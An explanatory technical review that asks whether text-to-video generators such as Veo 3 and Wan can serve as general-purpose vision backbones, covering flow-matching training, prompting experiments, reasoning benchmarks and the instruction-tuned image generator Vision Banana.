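# Video generation models as general-purpose vision backbones

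## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, a backbone is a large pretrained network whose learned features people reuse for many tasks. Language has such a backbone in models that learned only to predict text but now translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Computer vision, which extracts information from images and video, has no real equivalent. People still tend to pick different models for estimating the distance to each surface in a scene, outlining an object and locating a person's joints.

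Video generation models are a recent candidate for a general-purpose vision backbone. Models such as Google's Veo 3 turn a written description into a short clip. In a convincing clip of a cup sliding off a table, the cup keeps its shape, the camera position stays consistent and the fall looks plausible. Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether a network that can generate such clips has also learned something useful for analysing real video.

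### How language got its backbone

The precedent in language rests on one training objective, next-token prediction. A language model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that actually follows by maximising the sum over positions i of log P(u_i | u_(i−k), …, u_(i−1)), where u_i is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The next token in the text serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data. This is a form of generative pretraining, in which a model learns to produce data before anyone adapts it to a task.

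In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues showed in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* how little adaptation such a model needed. They pretrained a 12-layer transformer, the network design behind most current language and video models, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task, meaning they continued training it on labelled examples. The only new parameters were one linear output layer and the embeddings of a few delimiter tokens. For tasks with more than one input text, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the texts into a single sequence with a delimiter between them. The model beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tasks, often against architectures designed for a single task. On RTE, an inference dataset of only 2,490 examples, its accuracy was 56%, below the previous best of 61.7%.

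Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning still required a separate dataset for every new task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They instead specified the task in the input and left the model's weights unchanged. In zero-shot prompting, the input to their 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 contained only an instruction; few-shot prompting added demonstrations, usually between 10 and 100. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with several, outperforming fine-tuned models that also had no documents to consult. Prompting still worked poorly on other tasks, including some reading comprehension tests.

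Language models proved adaptable first and promptable only after they had become much larger, and this order is relevant to vision. An earlier attempt to prompt a much smaller model had reached only 4% on a standard question-answering test.

### Vision still has separate leaders

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that machine vision resembles language processing of a few years ago, with excellent models for single tasks but none that can solve any problem from a prompt. The leading models in 2026 largely fit this description. *SAM 3* (2025) presents Meta's segmentation model, which takes a short noun phrase or an example image, then outlines and tracks every matching object in a video. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a different network, which leads in estimating depth and camera position. It ranked first overall among the 52 models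 that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored on geometric tasks under one set of rules in *SpatialArena*. Khirodkar, Wen and colleagues (2026) present a third model, for images of people, in *Sapiens2* and report new best results on body pose, body-part segmentation and surface normals.

In Sapiens2, "separate" means that each task has its own output head and its own loss function (the quantity that training minimises), although all the tasks share a backbone that Khirodkar and colleagues pretrained on a billion images of people. The pose head produces a heatmap for each of 308 keypoints, while the segmentation head sorts pixels into 29 classes and is trained with a different loss. Adding a task to such a system means engineering a new head and a new loss, whereas a user can sometimes give a language model a new task by describing it in a sentence.

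Vision does have reusable backbones, but it lacks one that extends from geometry to language-guided segmentation, human pose and action recognition with as little extra machinery as a language model requires. Within geometry, Chen and colleagues found that general models are taking over from specialised ones. Networks that predict depth, cameras and 3D points together now match the single-image depth specialists on public data and lead on video depth. Many specialists also start from the same pretrained models. VGGT-Ω starts from a self-supervised image model, DINOv3, and a rival called D4RT starts from the video model VideoMAE, according to a table of competitors in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

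Vision-language models, which take images or video with text and answer in text, only partly fill the gap. They accept almost any question about a picture, but they measure poorly. In the same comparison, the best of them at estimating depth from a single image, Gemini 4 Argon, had an average relative error of 23%, against 10.8% for VGGT-Ω.

### Three tests of a backbone

Researchers have tried out video generators as backbones in three ways, and the results mean different things.

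One way to test a video generator on vision tasks is to prompt it without further training. Wiedemer and colleagues did this with Veo 3. They gave it an image and an instruction, such as to cover each object in a flat colour, and read the answer from the frames of the video it generated. This prompting test shows what a user could get from the system without modifying it.

The adaptation test allows further training. It measures how many tasks one network can learn and how much labelled data they require. The test covers GenCeption, a model that Wang and colleagues built from an open video generator. It also covers instruction tuning, which is light further training that teaches a model to follow task instructions and answer in a set format. The test must account for the amount of data because a large enough labelled dataset can make up for a poor starting point.

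In the frozen-feature test, the pretrained weights stay fixed. The experimenter runs the network, records its internal activations and trains only a small readout on them. The readout has to be small because a large one could learn to do the task itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the backbone. King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) tested Veo 3 this way in *Gen4U*. For action classification, they compared a linear readout of about 1 million parameters with an attention-based one of about 6 million.

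Passing one of these tests does not imply passing another. The language model of 2018 did well after fine-tuning, years before prompting became competitive. V-JEPA, a video model with strong frozen features, cannot take instructions because it has no text input. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, fine-tune well, but Khirodkar and colleagues observe that the models' features often need moderate to heavy supervision before they represent meaning reliably.

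Success at prompting can also mislead. The public interface to Veo 3 passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues accept that this language model, rather than the video generator, probably solves some tasks, such as Sudoku. When they gave several key tasks to a language model alone, it could not reliably solve them from the image. Even without a rewriter, the video generator produces its answer over many steps of computation, so no single layer in a single pass has to contain the answer in a form that a small readout could recover.

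### How a text-to-video model learns

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover video from noise, usually guided by a text description. The technical report *Wan* (2025) describes the open video diffusion model that GenCeption is built on. The model has three main components.

The first is a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder and decoder that convert pixels into a compressed form, the latent, and back again. Wan's encoder shrinks a video by a factor of 8 in height and width and by about 4 in time, and it stores 16 numbers at each remaining position. A clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels contains about 97 million colour values. Its latent measures 21 by 60 by 104 positions and contains about 2.1 million values. (The first frame has a latent frame to itself, and each later group of four frames shares one, which gives 21.)

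A diffusion transformer (DiT) groups the latent into patches of 2 by 2 positions, which turns the clip above into a sequence of 32,760 tokens. It then processes these tokens through a stack of attention layers. The third component, a text encoder, turns the caption into a sequence of vectors. Each DiT block uses these vectors through cross-attention, which weights the parts of the caption by their relevance to each video token.

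Wan's developers considered the text that accompanies web videos too simple, so they trained a captioning model to write dense descriptions of actions, object counts, spatial relations and camera movement. They used older vision systems to help prepare that model's training data. For the counting examples, they kept an image only if an object detector's count matched the number in its text. Pretraining a generator like Wan therefore involves no depth maps or masks, but the captions provide a great deal of information about what each clip contains, some of it filtered through earlier recognition models. This training relies more on human labels than the phrase "trained to generate video" suggests.

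To train the DiT, Wan's developers used flow matching, a method that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Take the clean latent z_0 of a training clip, draw random noise e of the same shape, choose a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t e

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between it moves along a straight line at a constant velocity, the derivative of z_t with respect to t:

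v = e − z_0

The network receives z_t, t and the caption, and outputs an estimate of v. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the true v, averaged over many clips, noise samples and times. Some papers, including *Wan*, define time in the opposite direction, with noise at 0 and clean data at 1, which reverses the sign of the velocity.

A latent of just two numbers is enough for an example. Let z_0 = (0.8, −0.4), e = (−0.2, 1.6) and t = 0.25. Then

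z_t = 0.75 × (0.8, −0.4) + 0.25 × (−0.2, 1.6) = (0.55, 0.10)

v = (−0.2, 1.6) − (0.8, −0.4) = (−1.0, 2.0)

If the network outputs (−0.8, 1.6) instead of the correct velocity (−1.0, 2.0), its squared error is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. The correct velocity recovers the clean latent exactly: z_t − t v = (0.55, 0.10) − 0.25 × (−1.0, 2.0) = (0.8, −0.4).

In general the network cannot be exactly right, because the same noisy latent can come from many different pairs of data and noise. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) explains that flow matching in effect models the average velocity over all these pairs. In the example, the pair z_0 = (0.6, 0.2) and e = (0.4, −0.2) also produces (0.55, 0.10) at t = 0.25, but with velocity (−0.2, −0.4). If these two pairs were the only possibilities and equally likely, the best output would be the mean velocity, (−0.6, 0.8). This implies a clean latent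 of (0.7, −0.1), halfway between the clean latents of the two pairs.

This is why generation takes many steps. The sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1, uses the network to predict a velocity, moves a short way towards t = 0 and repeats. Each step narrows down which clip the noise could belong to. Wan normally takes 50 steps. The path for each training pair is straight, but the averaged velocities need not form straight paths, so a single long step would generally produce a blurred mix of possible clips.

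At t = 1 the input contains no trace of the clip, so the best guess at z_0 is an average over the training data that fit the caption. At t = 0 the input is the clean latent and the noise is unknown, with an average of zero, so the best output is −z_0, the input with its sign reversed. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, reasoned that intermediate times are the hardest, so they sampled them more often in training. One distribution they used, the logit-normal, falls to zero at both ends, and Wan's developers also adopted it. GenCeption runs the network at t = 0, which is rarely sampled in pretraining and where the original task is nearly trivial. Gen4U instead adds a moderate amount of noise to the input before reading the features.

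King and colleagues describe Veo 3 as an older type of diffusion model. This type mixes data and noise in different proportions than Wan does, and predicts the noise e rather than the velocity. Given z_t and t, simple algebra converts a prediction of one into a prediction of the other, except at the very ends of the scale.

### Rival ways of pretraining

Video generation has four main competitors as a source of visual features.

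- Masked autoencoding hides much of an image or video, often 75% of an image's patches, and trains a network to reconstruct the missing pixels; VideoMAE is the best-known version for video.
- Feature prediction, the method of V-JEPA, also hides parts of a video, but the network predicts its own internal features for those parts and never has to reproduce pixels.
- Contrastive image-text training, as in CLIP and SigLIP, pulls the features of an image towards those of its own caption and pushes them away from the captions of other images.
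- Self-distillation, the method of the DINO models, trains a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" on different crops of the same image, where the teacher is a slowly updated average of past students.

Developers also combine these methods. Khirodkar and colleagues found that masked autoencoding preserves fine detail while a DINO-style objective organises images by meaning, so Sapiens2 uses both.

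Wang and colleagues argue that a general training objective for vision should teach a network how scenes change in space and time, tie its features to language, and have already been shown to work at large scale. In their view, text-to-video generation meets all three conditions and its rivals do not. For example, DINO and masked autoencoding involve no language, and video encoders remain far smaller than language models, whereas commercial demand has led to very large video generators. The weak point of the argument is the inference that a model that can produce plausible video also understands it. Earlier studies of frozen video diffusion features concluded that they captured low-level geometry but represented high-level meaning poorly, a conclusion that King and colleagues set out to overturn.

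### Tasks and measures

Vision researchers distinguish dense tasks, which need an answer for every pixel, from sparse tasks, which need only a few numbers. A specialist is a model trained for one task, and a generalist is one trained for several. The table lists the tasks that recur in the experiments with video generators.

| Task | What the model returns | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Distance from the camera at every pixel | AbsRel: average error as a fraction of the true depth (lower is better). Delta-1: share of pixels within 25% of the true depth (higher is better) |
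| Surface normals | The direction each visible surface faces | Mean angle between predicted and true direction, in degrees (lower is better) |
| Segmentation | A mask for each object | Mean intersection over union (mIoU): the area two masks share, divided by the area they cover together (higher is better) |
| Referring segmentation | A mask for the object that a phrase describes | J&F: the average of intersection over union and the accuracy of the outline (higher is better) |
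| Camera pose | The camera's position and orientation over time | Error in position along the path (ATE) and in movement and rotation between frames (RPE) (lower is better) |
| Keypoints | 2D or 3D positions of body joints | For 3D, the mean distance between predicted and true joints (MPJPE) (lower is better) |
| Action classification | One label for a whole clip | Top-1 accuracy: share of clips whose highest-ranked label is correct (higher is better) |

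Action classification is hard, even though each answer is a single label. King and colleagues used Something-Something V2, a dataset whose 174 classes often differ only in how a movement unfolds, such as pouring something into a container and pretending to pour it.

"Zero-shot" has two meanings in this literature. In zero-shot prompting, the model has had no training on the task. In zero-shot transfer, the model may have trained on the same task with other data, but not on the training set of the benchmark used to test it. GenCeption's depth results are zero-shot only in the transfer sense.

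Depth scores need particular care. If a wall is 4 metres away and a model places it at 4.4, the relative error is 0.10. But most models recover depth only up to an unknown scale, and some also up to an unknown shift, so evaluators first rescale and shift the prediction to fit the true depths. The fitting method can affect the score more than the choice of model. Chen and colleagues scored identical predictions in several ways and found that an ordinary least-squares fit raised the AbsRel of two strong models by 55 to 59% compared with a fit less sensitive to outliers. This increase is much larger than the gap in their ranking between VGGT-Ω, at 10.8%, and the best single-image specialist, MoGe-3, at 11.6%. AbsRel figures from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking models unless the papers used the same evaluation. Delta-1 has a different problem, because the best models already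 score near its maximum. On public single-image datasets, the best depth model places 96% of pixels within 25% of the true depth, but only 62% within 3%.

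## Prompting Veo 3 without any training

In September 2025, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how many vision tasks Veo 3 could do from instructions alone. They generated 18,384 videos with Veo 3 and its predecessor, Veo 2, covering 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they scored on test sets.

### From a first frame to an answer

Veo 3 uses the input image as its first frame and generates eight seconds of video, or 192 frames. The answer has to appear as a visible change to the scene. For edge detection, the prompt asks for an animation in which edges turn into black outlines and the objects fade away. For segmentation, the background turns green and one object after another takes on a flat colour. A program then finds the main new hues in a frame and assigns each pixel to the nearest one, which gives a mask for each object.

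The 62 tasks cover perception, physics, image editing and puzzles, and the researchers ran each one 12 times. Veo 3 removed blur and noise in all 12 attempts, marked requested points in a picture in 7 and segmented a photograph in 4. It guided a mouse through a maze to some cheese twice, and it coloured a black-and-white picture correctly and popped numbered bubbles in the right order once each. These rates are rough, because most tasks used a single image and the researchers themselves decided what counted as success. The perfect score on noise removal is also unsurprising, because diffusion models are trained to remove noise.

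The scored tasks allow firmer comparisons. The table shows five of the seven.

| Task | Test set | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detection (F1, which penalises missed and false edges) | 50 photographs | 0.77, best of ten attempts | 0.90 for a specialist |
| Segmenting every object (mIoU) | 50 photographs with one to three large objects | 0.74, best frame in ten attempts | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
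| Lining up all the animals in a picture | 54 pictures of one to nine animals | Up to 93%, best of ten | 69% for random guessing |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 50 mazes | 78%, best of ten | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing analogies that reflect or rotate an object | 50 of each kind | Below 33%, one attempt | 33% for random guessing |

The edge score probably understates how well Veo 3 detected edges, because some of its "false" edges were real details, such as foliage and tyre profiles, that the human annotators had not traced. The segmentation score overstates its performance, because the photographs were easy and the scoring paired each true mask with the best-fitting predicted one, without penalizing surplus masks. Even so, Veo 3 trailed the specialist SAM 2.

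Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on every irregular one. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes written as text and worse on 9×9 mazes. In the analogies, Veo 3 had to apply the change between two objects to a third. It handled changes of colour and size, but for reflections and rotations it tended to use the wrong axis, which explains how it could score below chance.

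Two of the failures that Wiedemer and colleagues list are in dense geometry, one of the main uses of a vision backbone. They prompted Veo 3 to turn a photograph into a depth map and supplied the colour scale, but it could do little more than separate foreground from background. When they asked for surface normals, it coloured two similar cubes inconsistently.

### The argument from language models

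Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that once video models are cheap and reliable enough, they will probably replace most specialised vision models. The researchers argue that language models became generalists through large-scale generative training on web data, and that video models are now trained the same way. Veo 3 can already attempt a wide range of tasks without being trained on them, though they do not claim that it is a competitive vision system yet.

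Wiedemer and colleagues answer two objections by comparing Veo 3 to GPT-3. The first is that specialist models still perform better. GPT-3 also scored well below fine-tuned models on many tasks, but general-purpose language models still replaced task-specific ones. Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. The second objection is that generating a video to obtain one mask costs too much. Developers once considered GPT-3 too expensive to deploy widely, but Wiedemer and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of language-model performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

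The comparison with GPT-3 is weakened by the test results, because GPT-3 beat fine-tuned models on some established tests, including TriviaQA, whereas Veo 3 trailed the specialists on both of its scored perception tasks. Two versions of one product are also too few to establish a trend. Cheaper computing could make a video generator affordable, but it would make specialists cheaper too, and they may remain the more sensible choice because a specialist can label an image in a single pass through a fairly small network.

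The abstract of the 2025 paper stated that video models "are on a path" to becoming generalist vision models. In the version for the 2026 ICML conference, Wiedemer and colleagues softened this to "may be".

### Chain-of-frames

Language models solve harder problems when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought. Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the frames of a generated video can serve the same purpose, which they call "chain-of-frames". In a maze video, a red circle moves along the path. Each frame shows the current state of the problem, and the next one changes it slightly. A video model can work directly in the image of the maze, whereas a language model has to describe the path in words or coordinates.

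The analogy to a language model's reasoning steps is looser than the name implies. A language model produces its steps in order, so each step can build on the text before it. A diffusion model such as Wan denoises all the frames of a clip together, so it does not finish the first frame before starting on the last. If the model works through a problem in stages, it more likely does so across the denoising steps than across the frames.

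In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open video generators change their solutions during denoising. They decoded partly denoised videos at several points up to the 40th step and compared the visible solutions. Between steps 4 and 10, 23% of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another. No more than 1% switched from a wrong solution to a correct one in any interval, and 91% did not change over the second half of denoising. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), a collection of training and test tasks for video models, cites another analysis that found several candidate solutions in the early steps, with all but one gradually eliminated. Together, the findings suggest that these generators choose a solution early and then refine it, with almost none of the error correction that makes chain-of-thought useful.

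### What the scores leave out

Most of the headline figures count a task as solved if any one of ten videos solves it, a measure called pass@10. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate of 14% per attempt gives a pass@10 of 78%, since 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78. Veo 3's true average success rate per attempt on the 5×5 mazes must be higher than 14% if some mazes are harder than others, but it could be far below 78%. The same formula gives the 69% for guessing in the animal task, since ten random guesses from one to nine will include the right number with probability 1 − (8/9)^10.

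Ten attempts are useful in practice only if a user can pick out a good one without knowing the answer. A program can check that a path stays inside a maze without knowing the solution, but choosing the best of ten edge maps requires the correct edge map, which a user does not have. The segmentation score of 0.74 also comes from the best of about 1,920 frames across ten videos. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore report results for the last frame as well, but these can be too low because Veo tends to keep animating a scene after it has finished the task. One remedy was to ask for a spinning colour wheel in a corner, which gave the model something to animate other than the solution.

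Majority voting picks the most common answer from several attempts, so it needs no answer key. On the analogies, results for reflections and rotations got worse as the number of votes grew. Voting helps when errors are random, but Veo 3 kept making the same error on these tasks.

A prompted video model's benchmark score depends partly on how well the prompt is written. Wording had a large effect on Veo 3's results in the symmetry task, which required it to mirror a pattern across a grid and colour every cell correctly. Across ten wordings, its success rate in one attempt ranged from 8% to 48% on 25 familiar shapes and from 4% to 68% on 25 random patterns. The most successful prompt was a request for an instant reflection along the central vertical axis, while a request for a realistic animation that completes the pattern did badly.

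The score may also partly reflect the prompt rewriter, which probably solved the 4×4 Sudoku that the system filled in correctly in 8 of 12 attempts. The researchers tested a language model alone only on robot navigation, mazes and symmetry, so for most of the other tasks, the results measure the rewriter and the video generator together.

### Harder questions and newer generators

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, were more sceptical of the same model. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, contains 59 prompts in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts, counting and medical images. Experts wrote most of the prompts by turning questions from existing reasoning tests into video instructions. The researchers generated six videos per prompt with each of six models and averaged the scores to limit the effect of a single lucky attempt. Gemini 2.5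 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria.

Sora 2, OpenAI's generator, had the highest average score, 1.72, and Veo 3 scored 1.45. On individual criteria, Veo 3 averaged 2.26 for keeping the relevant objects in view but only 0.54 for following the instruction. It found a conspicuous handbag but missed small objects in cluttered scenes, and it traced short paths with few branches but failed on longer ones. Its reflections looked plausible, but its gears meshed incorrectly. It also altered charts it was supposed to examine and distorted medical scans when it zoomed in.

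Guo and colleagues concluded that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Their benchmark is small, with at most seven prompts per category, and Gemini graded the videos using the prompt and general criteria, apparently without a correct answer for comparison. The benchmark's rankings within categories therefore mean little. The broad pattern is more credible because it matches failures that Wiedemer and colleagues had themselves published. In their videos, a falling glass didn't break and then tipped back upright, and two colliding objects paused at the moment of impact.

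Wiedemer and colleagues left physics out of the seven scored tasks because they considered it well covered by existing benchmarks. One of these, *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), comes from an overlapping group of researchers and compares generated clips with 396 filmed ones, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. It tested generators older than Veo 3. The Hao AI Lab tested Veo 3, Sora 2 and five other models on 200 undergraduate-level science experiments and found that even the best often produced smooth, realistic videos with wrong physics.

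Two larger benchmarks from 2026 cover newer models. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 generators on continuing a starting image with what would happen next, in 436 cases that cover world knowledge, human behaviour, logic, and text or data. A vision-language model answered five to seven questions about each video, and a language model compared its answers with the expected ones. The final score is A^0.8 × D^0.2, where A is the accuracy on all questions and D is the accuracy on those about the order and causes of events. This lowers the score of a video that has the right objects but the wrong process. The resulting ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.955 with human preferences.

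He and colleagues used 27 tasks with realistic images, such as moving a car through a maze along permitted tracks. They scored each video by multiplying its progress towards the goal by its compliance with the rules, so a video that reaches the goal by breaking the rules scores poorly. The table shows the results of both studies on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Generator | Wu and colleagues: overall | Logic cases only | He and colleagues: overall |
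|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 39.8 | 31.7 | 51.0 |
| Veo 3.1 (the Fast version in the first two columns) | 35.3 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| Sora 2 | 34.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 |
| Kling (version 3.0 in the last column) | 32.7 | 22.4 | 44.0 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (open) | 17.9 | 12.7 | 19.1 |
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 17.5 | 16.4 | 21.6 |

ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 leads both comparisons. The company's own evaluation in *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gave it 3.31 out of 5 for physical phenomena, up from 1.92 for version 1.5, so generators are still improving quickly. He and colleagues' absolute scores need careful interpretation because they kept a task only if at least one generator solved a sample of it and at least one failed, which rules out very high and very low averages. Their automatic judge agreed with people on 73% of paired comparisons. Veo 3.1 came second in one study and seventh of nine in the other, so the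 order depends on the choice of tasks.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, co-authored by Wiedemer, avoids AI judges. Most of its test tasks, such as collecting a key before opening a door of the same colour, have a single correct solution that a program can verify. Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480, both far below human performance. Three different scoring methods therefore lead to the same conclusion that, as of August 2026, the best video generators could solve some visual problems from a prompt, but none did so reliably.

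### Are the scores a lower bound?

Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do. A maze can appear as a black-and-white grid, a computer game or an aerial view of a flat, and the prompt can ask for a line, a moving object or a glowing path. They tried only a few of the possible combinations, so a better one may exist. They think this is true even for the tasks Veo 3 failed outright.

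The lower-bound argument is valid for a single task, since the best possible prompt cannot do worse than the one used. But the bound applies to the whole system, including its prompt rewriter, and often to the best of ten attempts. Any failure can also be blamed on the prompt, so the claim becomes testable only if someone measures how much the results improve with better prompts.

He and colleagues wrote the full solution into the prompt, which should have fixed most of the errors if the generators had mainly failed to work out what to do. Some commercial models improved to a limited extent, but many videos still failed to carry out the solution. Wu and colleagues compared vague prompts with ones that described the expected change. The descriptions raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.4%.

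Image style also matters. When He and colleagues redrew realistic scenes as line art, the models' ranking changed, and the open models were especially sensitive to the style. This supports Wiedemer and colleagues' advice to present abstract puzzles as realistic scenes, and it suggests that diagram-based tests underestimate video models' abilities.

Wiedemer and colleagues also compare Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning, which implies that further training would bring out abilities it already has. Results from the open model Wan 2.2 partly test this. After it was trained on a million synthetic puzzle videos from *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite*, its overall score on He and colleagues' benchmark rose from 21.5 to 41.2, above that of Veo 3.1. It gained 40.5 points on tasks that resembled the training puzzles in structure, 17.1 on those with a partial resemblance and 6.2 on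 the rest. The older Wan 2.1 became slightly worse on that last group. The gains should have been more even if training had mainly brought out an existing general ability, so most of the improvement looks like new learning. The lower-bound claim is therefore correct in a modest sense, because better prompts and images do reveal more ability, but nobody has shown that Veo 3 has much more ability that poor prompts fail to reveal.

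### Poor simulation and good perception

A vision backbone only has to recover what real frames already contain, not predict what happens next. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a laptop tilts, but the cup lying on its lid does not roll off. A network could make this mistake and still locate the cup and the lid exactly in the first frame. Such failures weaken the argument that a model must understand physics to produce convincing video, but they provide little evidence about whether its features are useful for perception.

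Wu and colleagues go further and argue that the bottleneck is reasoning about mechanisms and information "rather than visual recognition". Their evidence is that the commercial models did better on world knowledge and human behaviour than on logic. This is suggestive at most, because none of the four categories measures recognition by itself.

Some of the failures do look perceptual. Veo 3 could not find a tiny object even when the prompt described its position, and it highlighted random letters when Wiedemer and colleagues asked it to find a word in a grid. Generators also lose track of objects, as when a second car appears halfway through a maze. This problem could carry over to tasks such as following an object through a video, although a perception model gets real frames that keep showing where the object is.

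The open Wan models score near the bottom in these tests of events, yet Wang and colleagues built GenCeption from one of them. If GenCeption can match specialist models at depth or pose, then perception does not require skill at simulating events.

Prompting alone cannot show why Veo 3's depth maps fail. The network may lack information about depth, or it may have that information but not have been trained to express it as a colour scale. Either would produce the same bad video. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by reading the network's internal features, as King and colleagues did with Veo 3, or by giving it a small amount of training in the answer format, the approach used for Vision Banana, an instruction-tuned image generator.

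## Instruction-tuning an image generator: Vision Banana

The video generator Veo 3 may have produced poor depth maps because it lacked the skill to draw them. In April 2026, Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google tried to teach that skill to an image generator. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, they lightly fine-tuned Nano Banana Pro, Google's model for making and editing pictures, to draw depth maps, surface normals and masks in fixed formats. The tuned model, Vision Banana, matched or outscored specialist models on several benchmarks.

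An image generator is a useful control for claims about video training. Like a video generator, it learns to turn descriptions into realistic scenes, but it doesn't have to show how a scene changes. If it does as well as a video generator at depth estimation and segmentation, then learning to generate explains the performance on those tasks, and video adds little.

### Answers drawn as pictures

Gabeur and colleagues kept Nano Banana Pro's original training mixture and added vision tasks at what they describe as a very low ratio. They do not give the ratio, the number of labelled examples or the length of training. Google's in-house models annotated web photographs for segmentation, and rendering engines supplied synthetic scenes with exact geometry for depth and normals. None of the data came from the benchmarks' training sets, so the results are zero-shot transfer. However, a network that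 trains on another model's masks can learn some of that model's skill, and nobody outside Google can judge how much this contributed without knowing the number of masks.

Every answer is an ordinary colour image, which a program converts into numbers. For semantic segmentation, which labels each pixel with a class such as "road" or "person", the prompt lists the classes and a colour for each, and the program assigns every pixel to the class with the nearest colour. A surface normal, the direction a surface faces, has three components between −1 and 1, and each is encoded in one colour channel. A wall facing left is pinkish red, and a surface facing the camera is light blue.

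Separating individual objects of one class is harder, because the prompt cannot list a colour for each object when their number is unknown. The prompt therefore names one class and a background colour, and the model picks a different colour for each object. The decoding program groups neighbouring pixels of nearly the same colour, discards specks smaller than 0.02% of the image, and removes the thin halos that generators tend to paint along outlines. It also joins nearby pieces of the same colour, since they may belong to one object that is partly hidden behind another.

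This training did little damage to the model's original abilities. People preferred Vision Banana's images to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons for text-to-image generation and 47.8% for editing.

### Turning metres into colours

Depth is the most difficult quantity to draw, since distance has no upper limit and a colour channel has only 256 levels. Gabeur and colleagues first compress the distance d, in metres, to a number between 0 and 1:

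f(d) = 1 − (1 − d/(λc))^(λ+1)

They set λ = −3 and c = 10/3. Then λc = −10 and the exponent is −2, so the formula reduces to

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)^(−2)

A distance of 1 metre becomes 1 − 1/1.21 ≈ 0.17, and 10 metres becomes 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The first 4.1 metres take up half of the scale, and everything beyond 10 metres falls in the last quarter. The finer resolution at short range suits robots, which mostly need information about objects within reach, and benchmarks that measure error as a fraction of the true distance.

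The compressed number then becomes a position on a path through the colour cube, whose axes are red, green and blue, with black and white at opposite corners. The path runs from black to white along seven of the cube's edges and passes through every corner. A depth of 10 metres lies 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 edges from the start, a quarter of the way along the sixth edge. Only one channel changes along each edge, so the path has 7 × 255 = 1,785 steps, seven times as many as a greyscale image.

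To decode a pixel, the program finds the nearest point on the path and reads off its position u between 0 and 1. It then inverts the compression:

d = 10 × ((1 − u)^(−1/2) − 1)

For u = 0.75, this gives 10 × (2 − 1) = 10 metres. One colour step covers about 2 centimetres at that distance and 60 centimetres at 50 metres, so a slightly wrong shade causes a much larger error in the background. In a phone photograph of a temple in Kyoto, Vision Banana estimated that one point was 13.71 metres away, while Google Maps gave 12.87 metres. The 84-centimetre difference corresponds to about 24 of the 1,785 colour steps.

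The result is metric depth, which is distance in metres. Most depth models need extra information to produce it. Several use the camera's focal length, because a small object nearby and a large one far away can look the same in a photograph. Vision Banana uses no camera information in training or in use, so it has to infer scale from the familiar sizes of things. GenCeption uses a simpler depth encoding.

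### Results against specialists

The table compares Vision Banana with the best rivals that had not trained on the benchmark's own data, and with models that had.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best zero-shot transfer rival | Best model trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, Cityscapes (mIoU) | 69.9 | 65.2, SAM 3 | 84.2, SegMan-L |
| Objects described by a phrase, RefCOCOg (cumulative IoU) | 73.8 | 73.4, SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8, X-SAM |
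| Objects that a question implies, ReasonSeg (average IoU) | 79.3, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0, SAM 3 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0, LISA |
| Separate objects, SA-Co/Gold (cgF1) | 47.5, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.6, OWLv2 | 61.2, SAM 3 with Llama 3.2 |
| Metric depth on four datasets (delta-1) | 0.929 | 0.918, Depth Anything 3 | – |
| Surface normals on three indoor datasets (mean error) | 15.5° | 16.6°, Lotus-2 | – |

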